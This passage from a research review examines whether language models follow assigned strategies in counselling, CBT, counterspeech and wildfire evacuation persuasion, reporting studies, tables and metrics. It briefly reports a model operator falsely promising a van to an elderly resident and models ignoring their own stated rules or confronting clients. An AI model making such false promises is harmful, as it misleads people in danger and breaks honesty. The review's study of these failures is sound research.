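Sun and colleagues had models read the last five utterances of a counselling session, predict the motivational interviewing (MI) code for the therapist's next turn, and then write a reply to fit that code. They tested GPT-4 and six open models: Vicuna-13B, Flan-T5-XXL, two versions of Llama and two of Qwen. For comparison, they used a standard prompt with only the dialogue and the task.

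Six experts in motivational interviewing (MI) assessed replies in 100 conversation contexts. They rated their agreement from 1 to 5 with statements about each reply, for example that the strategy had effectively guided it. When the model had written a reply to follow the strategy, the experts saw more influence from the strategy and judged the reply a better fit for the conversation and for MI principles.

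Ratings like these don't show how many replies performed the strategy. In one example, a client is down to about five cigarettes a day, and the model predicts "affirm; closed question". It then praises the client for "managing it quite thoughtfully", asks "How do you feel about your current smoking pattern", and asks whether the client would like to make any changes. The experts gave this reply 5 out of 5. It contains an affirmation and a closed question, but its first question is open by the MI manuals' definition, so the reply would have failed if a developer had forbidden open questions.

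Fifty-five people without MI expertise rated replies in 200 contexts, and they disagreed with the experts about GPT-4. They found its replies less empathetic when it followed a named strategy. Its empathy scores were 3.68 with a strategy and 3.94 without one on AnnoMI, and 3.87 and 3.99 on BiMISC, a second collection of MI sessions. In the smoking example, they preferred the standard reply, which told the client to "keep doing what works best for you" and asked no questions.

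Sun and colleagues suggest that strict MI strategies can seem rigid to lay readers. Length may also affect their ratings, because naming a strategy shortened GPT-4's replies by 57% on AnnoMI and 40% on BiMISC. But Vicuna's empathy score on BiMISC rose from 3.59 to 3.85 even though its replies also got shorter. The human therapists' replies scored lowest, at about 2.9, so lay ratings are a poor guide to whether a reply does what a therapist would do.

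Zeng and Nakano (2025), in *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems*, tried a similar approach in live conversations. Their system, built on GPT-4o, keeps a structured record of the client's goals, problems, experiences and plans. Before each reply, it writes down an intent (question, affirmation, reflection, summary or other), the part of the record to focus on, and any information to ask for.

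They recruited 192 people online and divided them among four systems. Each person sent at least 20 messages about their diet or something else they wanted to change. Four annotators labelled the systems' sentences with codes from the MITI manual, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.60. The table compares three of the systems with human counsellors.

| Who replied | Sentences that persuade or confront | Sentences that question or reflect | Reflections per question | Complex share of reflections |
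|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.0% | 86.6% | 0.94 | 35.5% |
| Same system without the strategy step | 13.7% | 46.1% | 0.27 | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o with five sample dialogues | 9.8% | 11.7% | 1.06 | 50.4% |
| Human counsellors | 0.7% | 64.5% | 1.94 | 52.3% |

The version without the strategy step had the same record of the conversation and the same five intents, but it didn't work out a detailed strategy before writing. About one in seven of its sentences persuaded or confronted the user, so a list of acceptable strategies was evidently not enough to prevent this. However, the strategy step also showed the model what human counsellors had done at similar moments, and those examples may explain part of the improvement.

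### Assigning a code to each turn

*StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses separate agents to choose the strategy and write the reply. One agent plays a client with an invented history. A second labels the client's latest turn as favouring change, opposing it or neither, and picks a motivational interviewing (MI) code for the reply. A third plays the therapist and writes a reply to fit that code. Meng and colleagues generated 6,000 conversations this way, using six models.

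Their "strategy adherence" score compares the mix of codes in a session with an ideal mix: 50% reflections, 25% questions, 20% input (such as information, advice and affirmation) and 5% anything else. With *p* for the observed share of each type and *q* for its ideal share:

adherence = exp(−Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*))

A score of 1 means that the mix is ideal. The score does not measure how often replies performed their assigned code. For example, a therapist agent that followed every assignment would score only 0.5 if the second agent assigned nothing but reflections. It could also ignore every assignment and score 1 by happening to produce the ideal mix.

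| Model | Adherence score | Complex share of reflections | Open share of questions | Reflections per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-7B | 81.3% | 82.6% | 11.7% | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 81.0% | 99.0% | 19.8% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 80.9% | 98.3% | 6.9% | 3.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 80.1% | 97.4% | 29.0% | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 53.0% | 62.2% | 91.8% | 0.1 |
| Phi-4-14B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 95.2% | 0.5 |

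When Meng and colleagues removed the assigned codes from GPT-5-Nano's sessions, its adherence score fell from 80.9% to 64.2%. But the share of its questions that were open barely changed, from 6.9% to 6.6%, even though motivational interviewing favours open questions.

The labels may miss some open questions. In a sample conversation, the therapist agent, which has the code "reflection", tells an angry client that this sounds rough and then asks, "What's one small step you think could help you calm down". A human coder would record both a reflection and an open question. If the count allows only one code per turn, it leaves out the question.

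The figures for complex reflections are probably too high, because a program counts every reflection as complex unless it is very close to the client's words. Unrelated advice would therefore count as a complex reflection if the therapist agent had labelled it a reflection.

In another session, the therapist agent answers three turns in a row with variants of "That sounds like a solid plan", each labelled as a reflection. These replies are closer to praise, and they don't help the client make progress. Human raters gave the session 2 out of 5 for adherence to MI, while GPT-5-Nano, acting as LLM judge, gave it 5. Across 120 conversations, the judge's adherence scores barely correlated with those of two experts.

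### Withholding advice

Without instructions to hold back, models tend to talk a lot and offer solutions early. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2 each hold seven conversations advising simulated carers who had just learned that a relative had dementia. The models produced 1.8 to 3.3 times as many words as the carers. According to an LLM judge, Mistral Medium started solving problems before exploring the situation about four times per conversation, compared with once or less for each of the others.

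A detailed prompt can largely stop models from giving the kinds of advice that MI forbids. Jha and colleagues gave ten models a long description of MI's values, stages and skills, and told them to draw out the client's reasons for change rather than suggest reasons themselves. The models then wrote therapist turns for 96 example transcripts, which the researchers prepared from training videos and from memories of real clients. Coders found no confrontation and no persuasion without permission in any of the models' turns.

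To test their coders, Jha and colleagues also made directive transcripts by prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as an impatient expert who challenges the client's denial, lists the harms of the behaviour and prescribes a plan. The coders recorded 329 confrontations in a set of 100 transcripts. Nearly all of these were presumably in the 15 directive transcripts, since the models with the MI prompt didn't confront anyone. Gemini could apparently confront clients or not, depending on the prompt, but these figures don't show how consistently it stayed in the directive role.

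A model can give advice without committing a violation, since the MITI allows neutral information and persuasion with permission. Zeng and Nakano's system had no violations with the strategy step, but 4.9% of its sentences gave advice or information. An instruction to reflect without advising would rule out at least some of those sentences. Without the strategy step, 37.2% of the system's sentences gave advice or information, or confronted the user.

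Holding back may also be easier in a single reply than over a whole conversation. Jha and colleagues had each model continue a transcript in which every earlier therapist turn came from a human expert, and the models averaged above 4 out of 5 on the MITI's global scores. Jha and colleagues contrast these results with a study by Oster and colleagues, in which GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with actors and scored 2.5 for technical skill and 2.7 for relational skill. GPT-4o had a simpler prompt and a harder task, so either could explain its lower scores.

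### Reflections, questions and affirmations

Complex reflections are hard for people because the counsellor has to pick up on something the client hasn't quite said. Models produce many of them, and almost all the reflections that Jha and colleagues' models wrote for real sessions were complex, but it is less clear whether the meaning they added was right. In one session, a client whose father drank heavily said that he never smoked or drank until he graduated, and was more into sports. The psychiatrist replied "Okay." Gemini's reply was that the client had made "a very conscious choice" to go in a different direction from his father. That would count as a complex reflection, but the client had not said that he chose sports because of his father. He also had no chance to confirm or correct it, because his next line in the transcript was a response to "Okay."

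Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring favours models here. A simple "yeah" may be a more natural and helpful reply, but it receives no code, whereas a complex reflection counts towards competence. The models' tendency to interpret could be a problem for a developer who wants brief, simple reflections.

In Zeng and Nakano's full system, however, only 35.5% of reflections were complex, compared with 52.3% for human counsellors. The system's strategy specified a reflection but not whether it should be simple or complex, so a developer who wants complex reflections may have to ask for them.

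Models seem to have more trouble limiting their questions than asking them. Good motivational interviewing (MI) usually includes more reflections than questions. Jha and colleagues warned models in their prompt that ending every response with a question can seem mechanistic, and told them not to ask questions for the sake of it. But only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 had a median of more than two reflections per question on the 96 model transcripts. Questions made up 45% of all sentences from Zeng and Nakano's system and slightly outnumbered its reflections.

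Under Jha and colleagues' general MI prompt, most models made few statements that affirmed the client, emphasised autonomy or sought collaboration. The psychiatrist, who had unlimited time to write, made the most, and Grok-3 came second. This may reflect the models' default behaviour rather than a limit on their ability. In Sun and colleagues' smoking example, the strategy included an affirmation and the model wrote one. If that is typical, a developer could get more affirmations by asking for them at particular points.

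### Cognitive behavioural techniques

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is based on the idea that distress depends both on events and on how a person interprets them. One of its techniques is Socratic questioning, which *The Art of Socratic Inquiry* (2026) describes as structured inquiry that promotes critical reflection on beliefs and assumptions. Another is reappraisal, or reinterpreting a situation so that a negative view of it becomes more positive or neutral. *SPRI* (2025) describes an earlier framework, RESORT, in which models perform reappraisal by following principles written by experts.

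It can be hard to say whether a reply performs one of these techniques, because they come in degrees. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) sets out a four-point scale for reappraisal:

1. The reply accepts the person's interpretation, as in "It sounds like this situation felt really unfair."
2. It invites the person to consider other explanations but doesn't supply one.
3. It supplies one, for example that people sometimes react defensively when they are stressed.
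4. It guides the reinterpretation over several sentences and addresses how permanent or personal the cause is.

A developer who counted level 2 as a success could report much higher adherence from the same replies than one who required level 3.

In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models draft a reply using each of three techniques: validating and reflecting feelings, Socratic questioning, and offering an alternative perspective. Each model then scored its drafts and sent the best one to a simulated client. The study used 14 simulated clients, and each conversation lasted ten turns.

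In one example, a client insists that they are the company's best employee and make no errors, and asks how they could be wrong about their coworkers. Gemma's Socratic reply is a question about whether the client can recall any feedback that suggested room for improvement, which directly tests the client's belief. Mistral's reply was supposed to offer an alternative perspective, but it only mentions the importance of considering other perspectives and includes a suggestion to explore how a friend or colleague might see things. Because it doesn't supply a perspective, it would probably reach only level 2 on the reappraisal scale.

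Eight reviewers with backgrounds in psychology or related fields rated from 0 to 4 how strongly each technique appeared in the replies. For each technique, the table shows the share of ratings that were 3 or 4 and the share of turns in which the model had selected it.

| Model | Technique | Model selected it | Reviewers found it strongly present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Validation and reflection | 64% | 78% |
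| | Socratic questioning | 26% | 11% |
| | Alternative perspective | 10% | 27% |
| Gemma 3-12B | Validation and reflection | 21% | 64% |
| | Socratic questioning | 78% | 53% |
| | Alternative perspective | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Validation and reflection | 82% | 46% |
| | Socratic questioning | 18% | 61% |
| | Alternative perspective | 0% | 35% |

The strategy a model selected often differed from the one reviewers saw in its replies. GPT-OSS selected validation in about four turns out of five, but reviewers were more likely to see strong Socratic questioning. Gemma mostly selected Socratic questioning, but reviewers saw more validation.

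This is only a rough test of whether the replies matched their labels. The selections cover all 140 turns for each model, while the reviewers read only one ten-turn conversation per model. A reply can also combine techniques, and the reviewers often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was between −0.01 and 0.43). Still, the gaps are large enough that a model's own label shouldn't count as evidence that it performed the technique.

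Knowing about CBT doesn't seem to guarantee performing it well. In a preliminary experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave four models 220 multiple-choice questions based on licensing exams. DeepSeek-R1-8B did best, with 96% correct, but its replies got the lowest expert rating for effectiveness, at 3.53 out of 5.

In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025), mental health professionals read conversations with CRBot, a chatbot that guides people through cognitive restructuring, a longer CBT procedure for examining and replacing unhelpful thoughts. They all agreed that it could follow the three main phases of exploration, evaluation and substitution, and they praised its Socratic questions.

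Experts in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) were less impressed. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini an average of 2.99 out of 5 for their replies to seven ruptures, which are breakdowns in the relationship between therapist and client. The replies often validated the client's feelings well, but did not always show how to move on to exploring the problem or solving it together. A developer who specified all these steps might therefore get only the first.

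### Do models do what they say they will do?

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied a related question in poker, where a program can check each step. LLM agents playing Texas Hold'em wrote their decision on a labelled line before acting. The action contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a program instead tried to extract the decision from free text, the apparent contradiction rates for Haiku and Flash-Lite were 26% and 22%, largely because the program picked out the wrong phrase.

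The agents were worse at reaching the decision. In a separate test, Haiku stated its chance of winning, the pot odds (the cost of staying in as a share of the resulting pot), a rule for choosing, and its decision. The rule was to raise if the chance of winning exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 0.42 chance of winning against pot odds of 0.167 and restated the rule correctly, but then called instead of raising, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

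Haiku broke its own restated rule this way in about 11% of decisions, and it was too cautious in 99.5% of those cases. A stricter prompt telling it to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved the rate. DeepSeek misapplied the rule in only about 3% of decisions.

Choosing a move in poker resembles strategy selection, and making the move resembles realisation, so these results suggest that realisation is the easier step. In Sun and colleagues' study, GPT-4 predicted the human therapist's MI code 50% of the time on AnnoMI and 34% on BiMISC. The study's experts judged the predicted strategies a better fit for the conversation than the codes of the therapists' actual replies, so many of the mismatches were probably reasonable alternatives. The percentages don't show how often selection failed, so they don't confirm that it is the harder step.

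The comparison with poker is also weak because a poker decision is easy to carry out. An agent that has decided to call only has to put the word "call" in the right field, whereas a model that has decided to reflect must write sentences that actually reflect and leave out whatever the instruction forbids. Wang's check is more like confirming that a therapist agent labelled its reply a reflection. Meng and colleagues' agent used that label even when the reply ended with a question.

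The decisions that Wang's agents followed so reliably were their own, and instructions in the prompt had less effect. Adding the betting rule raised how often Haiku made the recommended move from 53.1% to 54.6%, but lowered it from 55.9% to 49.3% for Flash-Lite. Telling Haiku to play in a tight, aggressive style changed its figure by only 2.4 points, although this measure doesn't directly capture style. A developer's instruction to follow a therapeutic strategy also comes from outside the model. Zeng and Nakano's results suggest that it may help to have the model turn such an instruction into a specific decision before each reply.

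That might not be enough for conditional instructions. Like the betting rule, "Advise only if the client has given permission" requires the model to judge a condition and then act on the result. Haiku often estimated its chances correctly, restated the rule correctly and still didn't follow it. A counselling model could correctly judge that the client hasn't given permission and still give advice.

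## Can models hold to a rhetorical or persuasive strategy?

In motivational interviewing, persuasion counts against the counsellor, but some chatbots are built to persuade people, for example to donate or to evacuate from a wildfire. Their developers may want to control how the model persuades, such as by having it argue from evidence without frightening anyone. Few experiments assign a model a named rhetorical strategy and then label the output to check whether the model used it. The closest ones concern replies to hate speech, where models followed some strategies almost every time and others rarely.

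### What a rhetorical instruction can specify

A developer can specify which type of appeal a model should use. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses the three classical types: *logos* (appeals to reason), *pathos* (appeals to emotion) and *ethos* (appeals to credibility). A reply can combine them, such as by following a statistic with a sad story, so the study's LLM judge decides separately whether each type is present. A developer who tells a model to use logos and avoid pathos also needs to check for each type separately, because a single label for the main appeal would not show that a mostly logical reply ended with a frightening sentence.

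An instruction can also name an argument scheme, a common pattern of reasoning such as arguing from an analogy or from an action's consequences. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that each scheme comes with critical questions that identify how the argument could fail. For example, someone who says that a town should ban cars because a similar town did so successfully is arguing from analogy, and one critical question is whether the towns are really alike. The scheme doesn't determine the kind of appeal, since an argument from consequences could appeal to reason by citing accident statistics or to emotion by describing a child's funeral.

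On a smaller scale, an instruction can specify the discourse relation between one piece of text and the next. After "He came to my house", a continuation that starts with "because" usually gives a cause, and one that starts with "but" usually gives a contrast. Finally, a developer can specify how strong a quality should be, for example by asking for an argument that is moderately persuasive and slightly funny.

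### Assigned replies to hate speech

*Counterspeech* is a reply to hateful speech meant to defuse it or change the minds of the people involved. According to *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), the most common list of strategies includes presenting facts, pointing out hypocrisy, warning of consequences, affiliation, denouncing, humour and tone. Later researchers split tone into positive and hostile, and added counter-questions.

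In *CrowdCounter*, Saha, Datta and colleagues (2024) came closest to directly testing whether models follow such strategies. They paid crowdworkers to write counterspeech of six assigned types, then fine-tuned DialoGPT, Flan-T5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on it. Each model then answered new hateful posts with each type of counterspeech, and GPT-4 and a fine-tuned Flan-T5 classifier labelled the replies.

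The table gives the range across the four models. GPT-4's figure is the share of replies in which it detected the assigned strategy, possibly alongside others. The classifier's figure is a precision score, which normally falls when a classifier misses the assigned strategy or detects extra ones.

| Assigned strategy | GPT-4 saw it in | Classifier's precision score |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of consequences | 92–99% | 0.76–0.94 |
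| Question | 89–96% | 0.68–0.92 |
| Contradiction | 70–87% | 0.02–0.05 |
| Empathy | 37–84% | 0.11–0.32 |
| Shaming | 27–43% | 0.00 |
| Humour | 6–17% | 0.25–0.31 |

Both labellers identified most of the warnings and questions, and neither found much humour. The result for contradiction depends almost entirely on the labeller. The classifier's score of zero for shaming is probably due to a fault in the classifier, since GPT-4 labelled about a third of the same replies as shaming.

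Neither labeller was very accurate. Both had an F1 score of 0.49 on counterspeech that people had already labelled. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect labeller would score 1. GPT-4 found 66% of the correct labels, but only 38% of the labels it gave were correct, so its figures for contradiction are probably too high. The results for warnings and questions are more convincing because two quite different labellers agreed.

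GPT-4 gave its highest scores for warnings, questions, empathy and shaming to DialoGPT, which is about a thirtieth of the size of the Llama models. This suggests that more fluent models don't necessarily follow strategies better. It doesn't show that smaller models follow them better, because Saha and colleagues ran the Llama models in a compressed form that may have made them worse.

The published results don't show which strategies the labellers saw in place of the assigned ones, so a developer can't tell, for example, whether a failed joke came across as shaming or as a plain objection. Some confusion also comes from the categories themselves, since the crowdworkers marked extra strategies in about a third of the replies they wrote themselves.

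Questions are especially easy to confuse with other strategies. *Echoes of Norms* (2026) notes that earlier studies used the label "question" with different meanings, and it moves one of those meanings into a category for pointing out hypocrisy or contradictions. In an example from *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2025), someone on Twitter suggests that every Democrat is a sex criminal, and a reply asks why nobody is in jail if there is real evidence. Lin and colleagues label the reply a counter-question, but it also points out a contradiction. A classifier could score well on questions just by looking for question marks.

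Lin and colleagues assigned nine strategies to four models and measured the replies' overlap with human replies, diversity, argument quality and toxicity. They did not label the replies to check for the assigned strategies. Labelling would have been difficult, because their annotators' agreement on the strategies in human replies was low (kappa = 0.352).

Their toxicity scores do suggest that the assigned strategies had some effect. GPT-4's replies averaged 0.123 when it was supposed to use hostile language and 0.038 when it was supposed to be positive. But the human replies in the dataset averaged 0.13 across all strategies, so GPT-4's attempts at hostility were only about as toxic as the average human reply. It may have softened the hostile strategy.

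A developer might want a model to soften its replies, but softening can conflict with the assigned strategy. *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (2024) describes a system that first learns to write replies with one of four intents: positive, informative, questioning or denouncing. A final stage of reinforcement learning then rewards replies for being effective and non-toxic. A reply that was supposed to denounce a post but politely corrected it instead could score well on both effectiveness and non-toxicity.

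### Assigned appeals and argument schemes

There is even less evidence on appeals. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), models rewrote arguments to be more emotional, using imagery, storytelling, loaded words or vivid language. The researchers checked whether each new version had the intended emotion, kept the original reasoning and was coherent. Most models kept the reasoning every time, except with vivid language, when only Qwen3-32B did. Coherence scores ranged from 0.00 for o3-mini with imagery to 1.00 for several models with loaded words or vivid language.

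These scores measure whether a rewrite preserved what it should and conveyed the right emotion, but not whether it used the assigned technique. A model told to tell a story could instead convey the right emotion with a few loaded words. Models do seem to have treated the techniques differently, since storytelling lengthened the text by 24.5 words on average and loaded words by only 4.5.

Other researchers count rhetorical techniques without assigning them one at a time. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) compares how often name-calling, loaded language, appeals to fear and other techniques appear in text from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 3. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 differed significantly on all six techniques compared. The choice of model therefore affects the rhetoric a developer gets by default, but these counts can't show whether either model would leave out appeals to fear when told to.

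The closest work on argument schemes is *ArgU* (2023), which controls a model's arguments with special codes and uses reasoning patterns derived from the philosopher Douglas Walton's catalogue of schemes. A direct test would assign a current chatbot a scheme, such as analogy, and have people label the argument it writes.

One reason for the shortage is that persuasion researchers mostly care about whether people change their minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to cover work up to October 2025, excludes studies that measure only the text and not a recipient's response. That is reasonable for a survey of persuasion, but when an experiment measures only recipients' responses, a model that was told to use evidence and used fear instead would count as a success if it convinced its readers.

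Another reason may be that appeals are hard to label automatically. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), language models given no examples were only moderately good at detecting persuasion strategies in sentences. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that LLM labellers generally agreed with each other less than human labellers did, especially on the more subjective categories.

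A more encouraging result comes from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), which uses an LLM judge to look for 11 manipulative strategies, such as giving false information, that models may use when trained to persuade. Human reviewers agreed with the judge 95% of the time (kappa 0.81). However, they checked only 30 samples, and seeing the judge's verdicts probably made them more likely to agree.

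Counting words associated with a strategy isn't a good substitute for labelling the strategy itself. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of LLM agents arguing over an online purchase with people in the same dispute, looking at strategies based on interests, rights and power. Of four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the most human-like mix of strategies, with a gap of 0.018 compared with 0.10 or more for the others, but it was the furthest from humans in its use of words associated with those strategies. Kwon and colleagues gave the agents personalities and priorities but no strategy to follow, so the results don't measure adherence.

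### Relations between sentences

In 2024, it was still difficult to get a small model to follow even a simple rhetorical instruction. Zingale and Kalita (2024), in *Language Model Sentence Completion with a Parser-Driven Rhetorical Control Method*, found that BLOOM 1.7B could not complete sentences with a chosen discourse relation when prompted to, so they intervened as the model chose each token.

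The model first proposes its most likely next tokens. A discourse parser, a program that identifies how parts of a text relate, then scores how well each one would fit the intended relation. With *P* for the model's probability, *D* for the parser's score and α for the parser's influence, the system picks the token with the highest value of:

*P*^(1−α) × *D*^α

Zingale and Kalita set α to 0.7. If the model gives "and" a probability of 0.5 and "but" a probability of 0.2, and the parser scores them 0.1 and 0.6 for contrast, the combined values are about 0.16 and 0.43, so the system writes "but".

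The study tried seven relations on each of 80 sentences. The parser found the intended relation in 80.2% of the completions. The rate ranged from 100% for joining two similar points to 33.8% for evaluation, in which the second part of the text is a judgment about the first. The rate for contrast was 95%.

The same parser steered and scored the text, so the 80.2% partly measures how well the system satisfied its own parser. Human ratings were less impressive, averaging 3.49 out of 5 for fit. The parser scored control of cause much higher (96.3%) than control of condition (58.8%), but people rated the fit of the two almost the same, at 3.47 and 3.25.

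The parser mainly influenced the first few tokens. Once the model had written a word like "but", it usually continued with a contrast without the parser's help. *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs* (2024) similarly gives a model the first few words of a warning, a question or another type of reply. This takes little effort and may work well for a short sentence, but in a longer reply a model could open with empathy and still end by shaming the reader.

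### Degrees of a quality

*Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.2-11B, Gemma 3-12B and Qwen3-14B could control the strength of six qualities in their writing: humour, persuasiveness, clarity, politeness, assertiveness and formality. Each prompt specified one of five levels for a quality, from 0 (absent) to 4 (as strong as possible). The models wrote arguments for a claim, continued stories, and turned structured data into prose, with 75 examples of each task.

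For every example, a model wrote five versions, one at each level. GPT-4.1 compared them two at a time and chose the one with more of the quality. It saw each pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever came first. Labroo and colleagues used these choices to rank the five versions, and then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between that ranking and the intended one. If *d* is the difference between a version's actual and intended ranks, and there are no ties, the correlation for five versions is:

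ρ = 1 − Σ*d*² / 20

The correlation is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a reversed order, and 0 on average for random orders. Swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it only to 0.9. If a model swaps levels 0 and 2 as well as levels 3 and 4, the correlation is 0.5.

Labroo and colleagues then added a second quality to the prompt. They paired humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness, because people can tell the qualities in each pair apart and might want to set them separately. The table gives the average correlations for arguments. In the columns marked "paired", the prompt also fixed the other quality at one of five levels, and each figure is the average across all five.

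| Quality | Llama, alone | Llama, paired | Gemma, alone | Gemma, paired | Qwen, alone | Qwen, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Clarity | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Politeness | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Formality | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
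| Assertiveness | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Llama's control of humour fell from 0.76 to 0.51 when the prompt also set a level of persuasiveness. Qwen's control of persuasiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.84 when the prompt also set a level of humour. Qwen still put the versions in roughly the right order, whereas Llama made serious mistakes.

Only part of the decline could come from jokes making an argument less persuasive. Llama's correlation for persuasiveness was 0.52 when the prompt asked for no humour and 0.59 when it asked for as much as possible, so simply having a second instruction seems to have been a problem for Llama. A conflict between humour and persuasiveness is more plausible for Gemma, whose correlation was 0.96 with no humour and 0.77 with the most.

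The results also depended on the task. In stories, Gemma controlled clarity well (0.92), but much less well when the prompt also set a politeness level (0.35). When it turned data into prose with a politeness level set, the correlation for clarity was −0.25, so the versions meant to be clearer tended to be less clear. Clarity may be hard to control because models have learned to write clearly whatever the prompt says, or because the judge had trouble telling the versions apart. Labroo and colleagues tested only prompting, and no models above 14 billion parameters, so these problems might not occur in much larger models.

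Even a perfect correlation on this test would be weak evidence that a model can follow a strategy, because the correlation depends only on the order of the five versions. A model could put jokes in all of them, including the one that was supposed to have none, and still get a correlation of 1 if each version was funnier than the last.

Persuasiveness is also an effect that a writer hopes to have, and there are many ways to achieve it. A model could make its argument more persuasive by adding statistics at one level and a terrifying story at the next. This would follow Labroo and colleagues' instruction but break an instruction to argue from evidence and not from fear. Another model might use only logical appeals whenever a developer asks, yet be unable to write five versions that differ slightly in strength.

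The effect of adding a second instruction may matter more for strategy than the correlations. Developers rarely specify a strategy alone. They also ask for brevity, a friendly tone or a particular reading level, and a model that follows the strategy in a simple test may follow it less well when the prompt includes these other instructions.

### Persuading people to evacuate

*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied persuasion in live conversations. A fire department operator contacts a resident in danger from a wildfire and tries to get them to leave. Some residents don't want to go, such as Bob, who is busy with work. Others need help, such as Ross, whose van has broken down with elderly patients inside.

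DiPS (Dialogue Policy Selection) has several persuasion strategies based on how operators had talked to particular residents. At each turn, a strategy planner uses the resident's recent messages to pick one. GPT-4o-mini then writes the reply, with examples of that strategy in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared DiPS with a plain prompt and with a version that retrieved examples from successful operators without choosing a strategy. The table shows how often the resident agreed to leave.

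| Who played the residents | Plain prompt | Retrieved examples | DiPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, first version | 81% | 78% | 63% |
| People | 74% | 68% | 79% |
| Simulated users, revised version | 88% | 78% | 92% |

DiPS did worst in the first simulation and best with people, though its lead with people was small. The percentages in that row give each character equal weight, but by raw count DiPS convinced people in 44 of 54 conversations and the plain prompt in 42 of 54.

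Zhang and colleagues also compared the model operators with human operators from earlier studies, using the four characters that both had faced. Human operators convinced 89% of residents, and model operators convinced 72%. The gap was largest for characters who needed practical help. Ross, for example, agreed to the plan in 93% of conversations with human operators but 50% with models.

The models' language was plausible, but they often failed to make a concrete or coherent commitment, which Zhang and colleagues call a "logistical commitment gap." In one conversation, a human operator tells Ross almost immediately that a van is on its way. In another, a model operator with the plain prompt keeps telling Ross to evacuate. When Ross asks when the rescue is coming, it replies that rescue units are overwhelmed and cannot send a vehicle. When he explains that the passengers use walkers and wheelchairs,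 it tells him to assist them and find a safe vehicle. The conversation ends after 15 turns without an agreement.

Part of this gap may be due to what the operators knew they could offer. In the original exercise, human operators managed a ground vehicle as well as drones, while the models' prompts in the conversations with people didn't list any resources. In the first simulation, a model with the same plain prompt promised an elderly resident a van within 20 minutes, even though its instructions didn't mention one. She agreed to go, and a human annotator counted the conversation as a success, although in a real fire a false promise of a van would be worse than no promise.

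Zhang and colleagues scored whether the resident agreed to leave, not whether each reply used the chosen strategy, so these figures don't measure adherence. In the revised version, the prompt told the model to apply the strategy only if it fitted what the resident had said. The choice of strategy did affect the conversations, though. The simulated Ross agreed to leave in all five trials when the operator used the strategy based on earlier conversations with Ross, and in none of five when it used the one based on conversations with Bob.

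The model operators were also less persuasive when people did something unexpected. They convinced 77% to 84% of participants who kept to the expected script, but only 47% to 60% of those who made new demands or otherwise departed from it. People who depart from the script may just be harder to convince, which could explain part of the gap. But a test in which every listener behaves as expected would probably overestimate how well a model can persuade.

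## Why does adherence weaken in long conversations?

A developer usually gives a chatbot its strategy once, in the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. The strategy stays in the model's input for every reply, but it makes up a smaller share of that input as the conversation grows. Madani, Saha and Srihari noticed in *Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations* (2024) that Llama models' replies became more generic as conversations went on, whatever strategy the prompt specified.

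In one experiment, researchers cut off emotional-support conversations from the ESConv dataset at random points between the 5th and 23rd turns, just after the person seeking help had spoken. They told a model to write the supporter's next message using one of 15 strategies, such as clarification, offering hope or suggesting options. A classifier labelled the strategy in each reply. With a standard prompt, Llama-2-7B used the assigned strategy in 14.4% of replies, only about twice the rate expected from choosing strategies at random. Llama-3-8B did so in 59.4%. Both models are small and old, so these figures are a poor guide to current chatbots, but the experiment is a useful test of one explanation for drift.

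### Attention to the strategy

A language model produces each token by combining information from the tokens before it, giving each one a weight. These *attention* weights add up to 1, so a longer conversation divides the same total among more tokens.

Madani and colleagues suspected that models drift because they pay less attention to the strategy as the conversation grows. They defined *Strategy Relevant Attention* (SRA) as the average weight that the tokens of a reply give to the tokens that describe the strategy:

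SRA = (1 / *RK*) Σ*ᵣ* Σ*ₖ* *A*(*r*, *k*)

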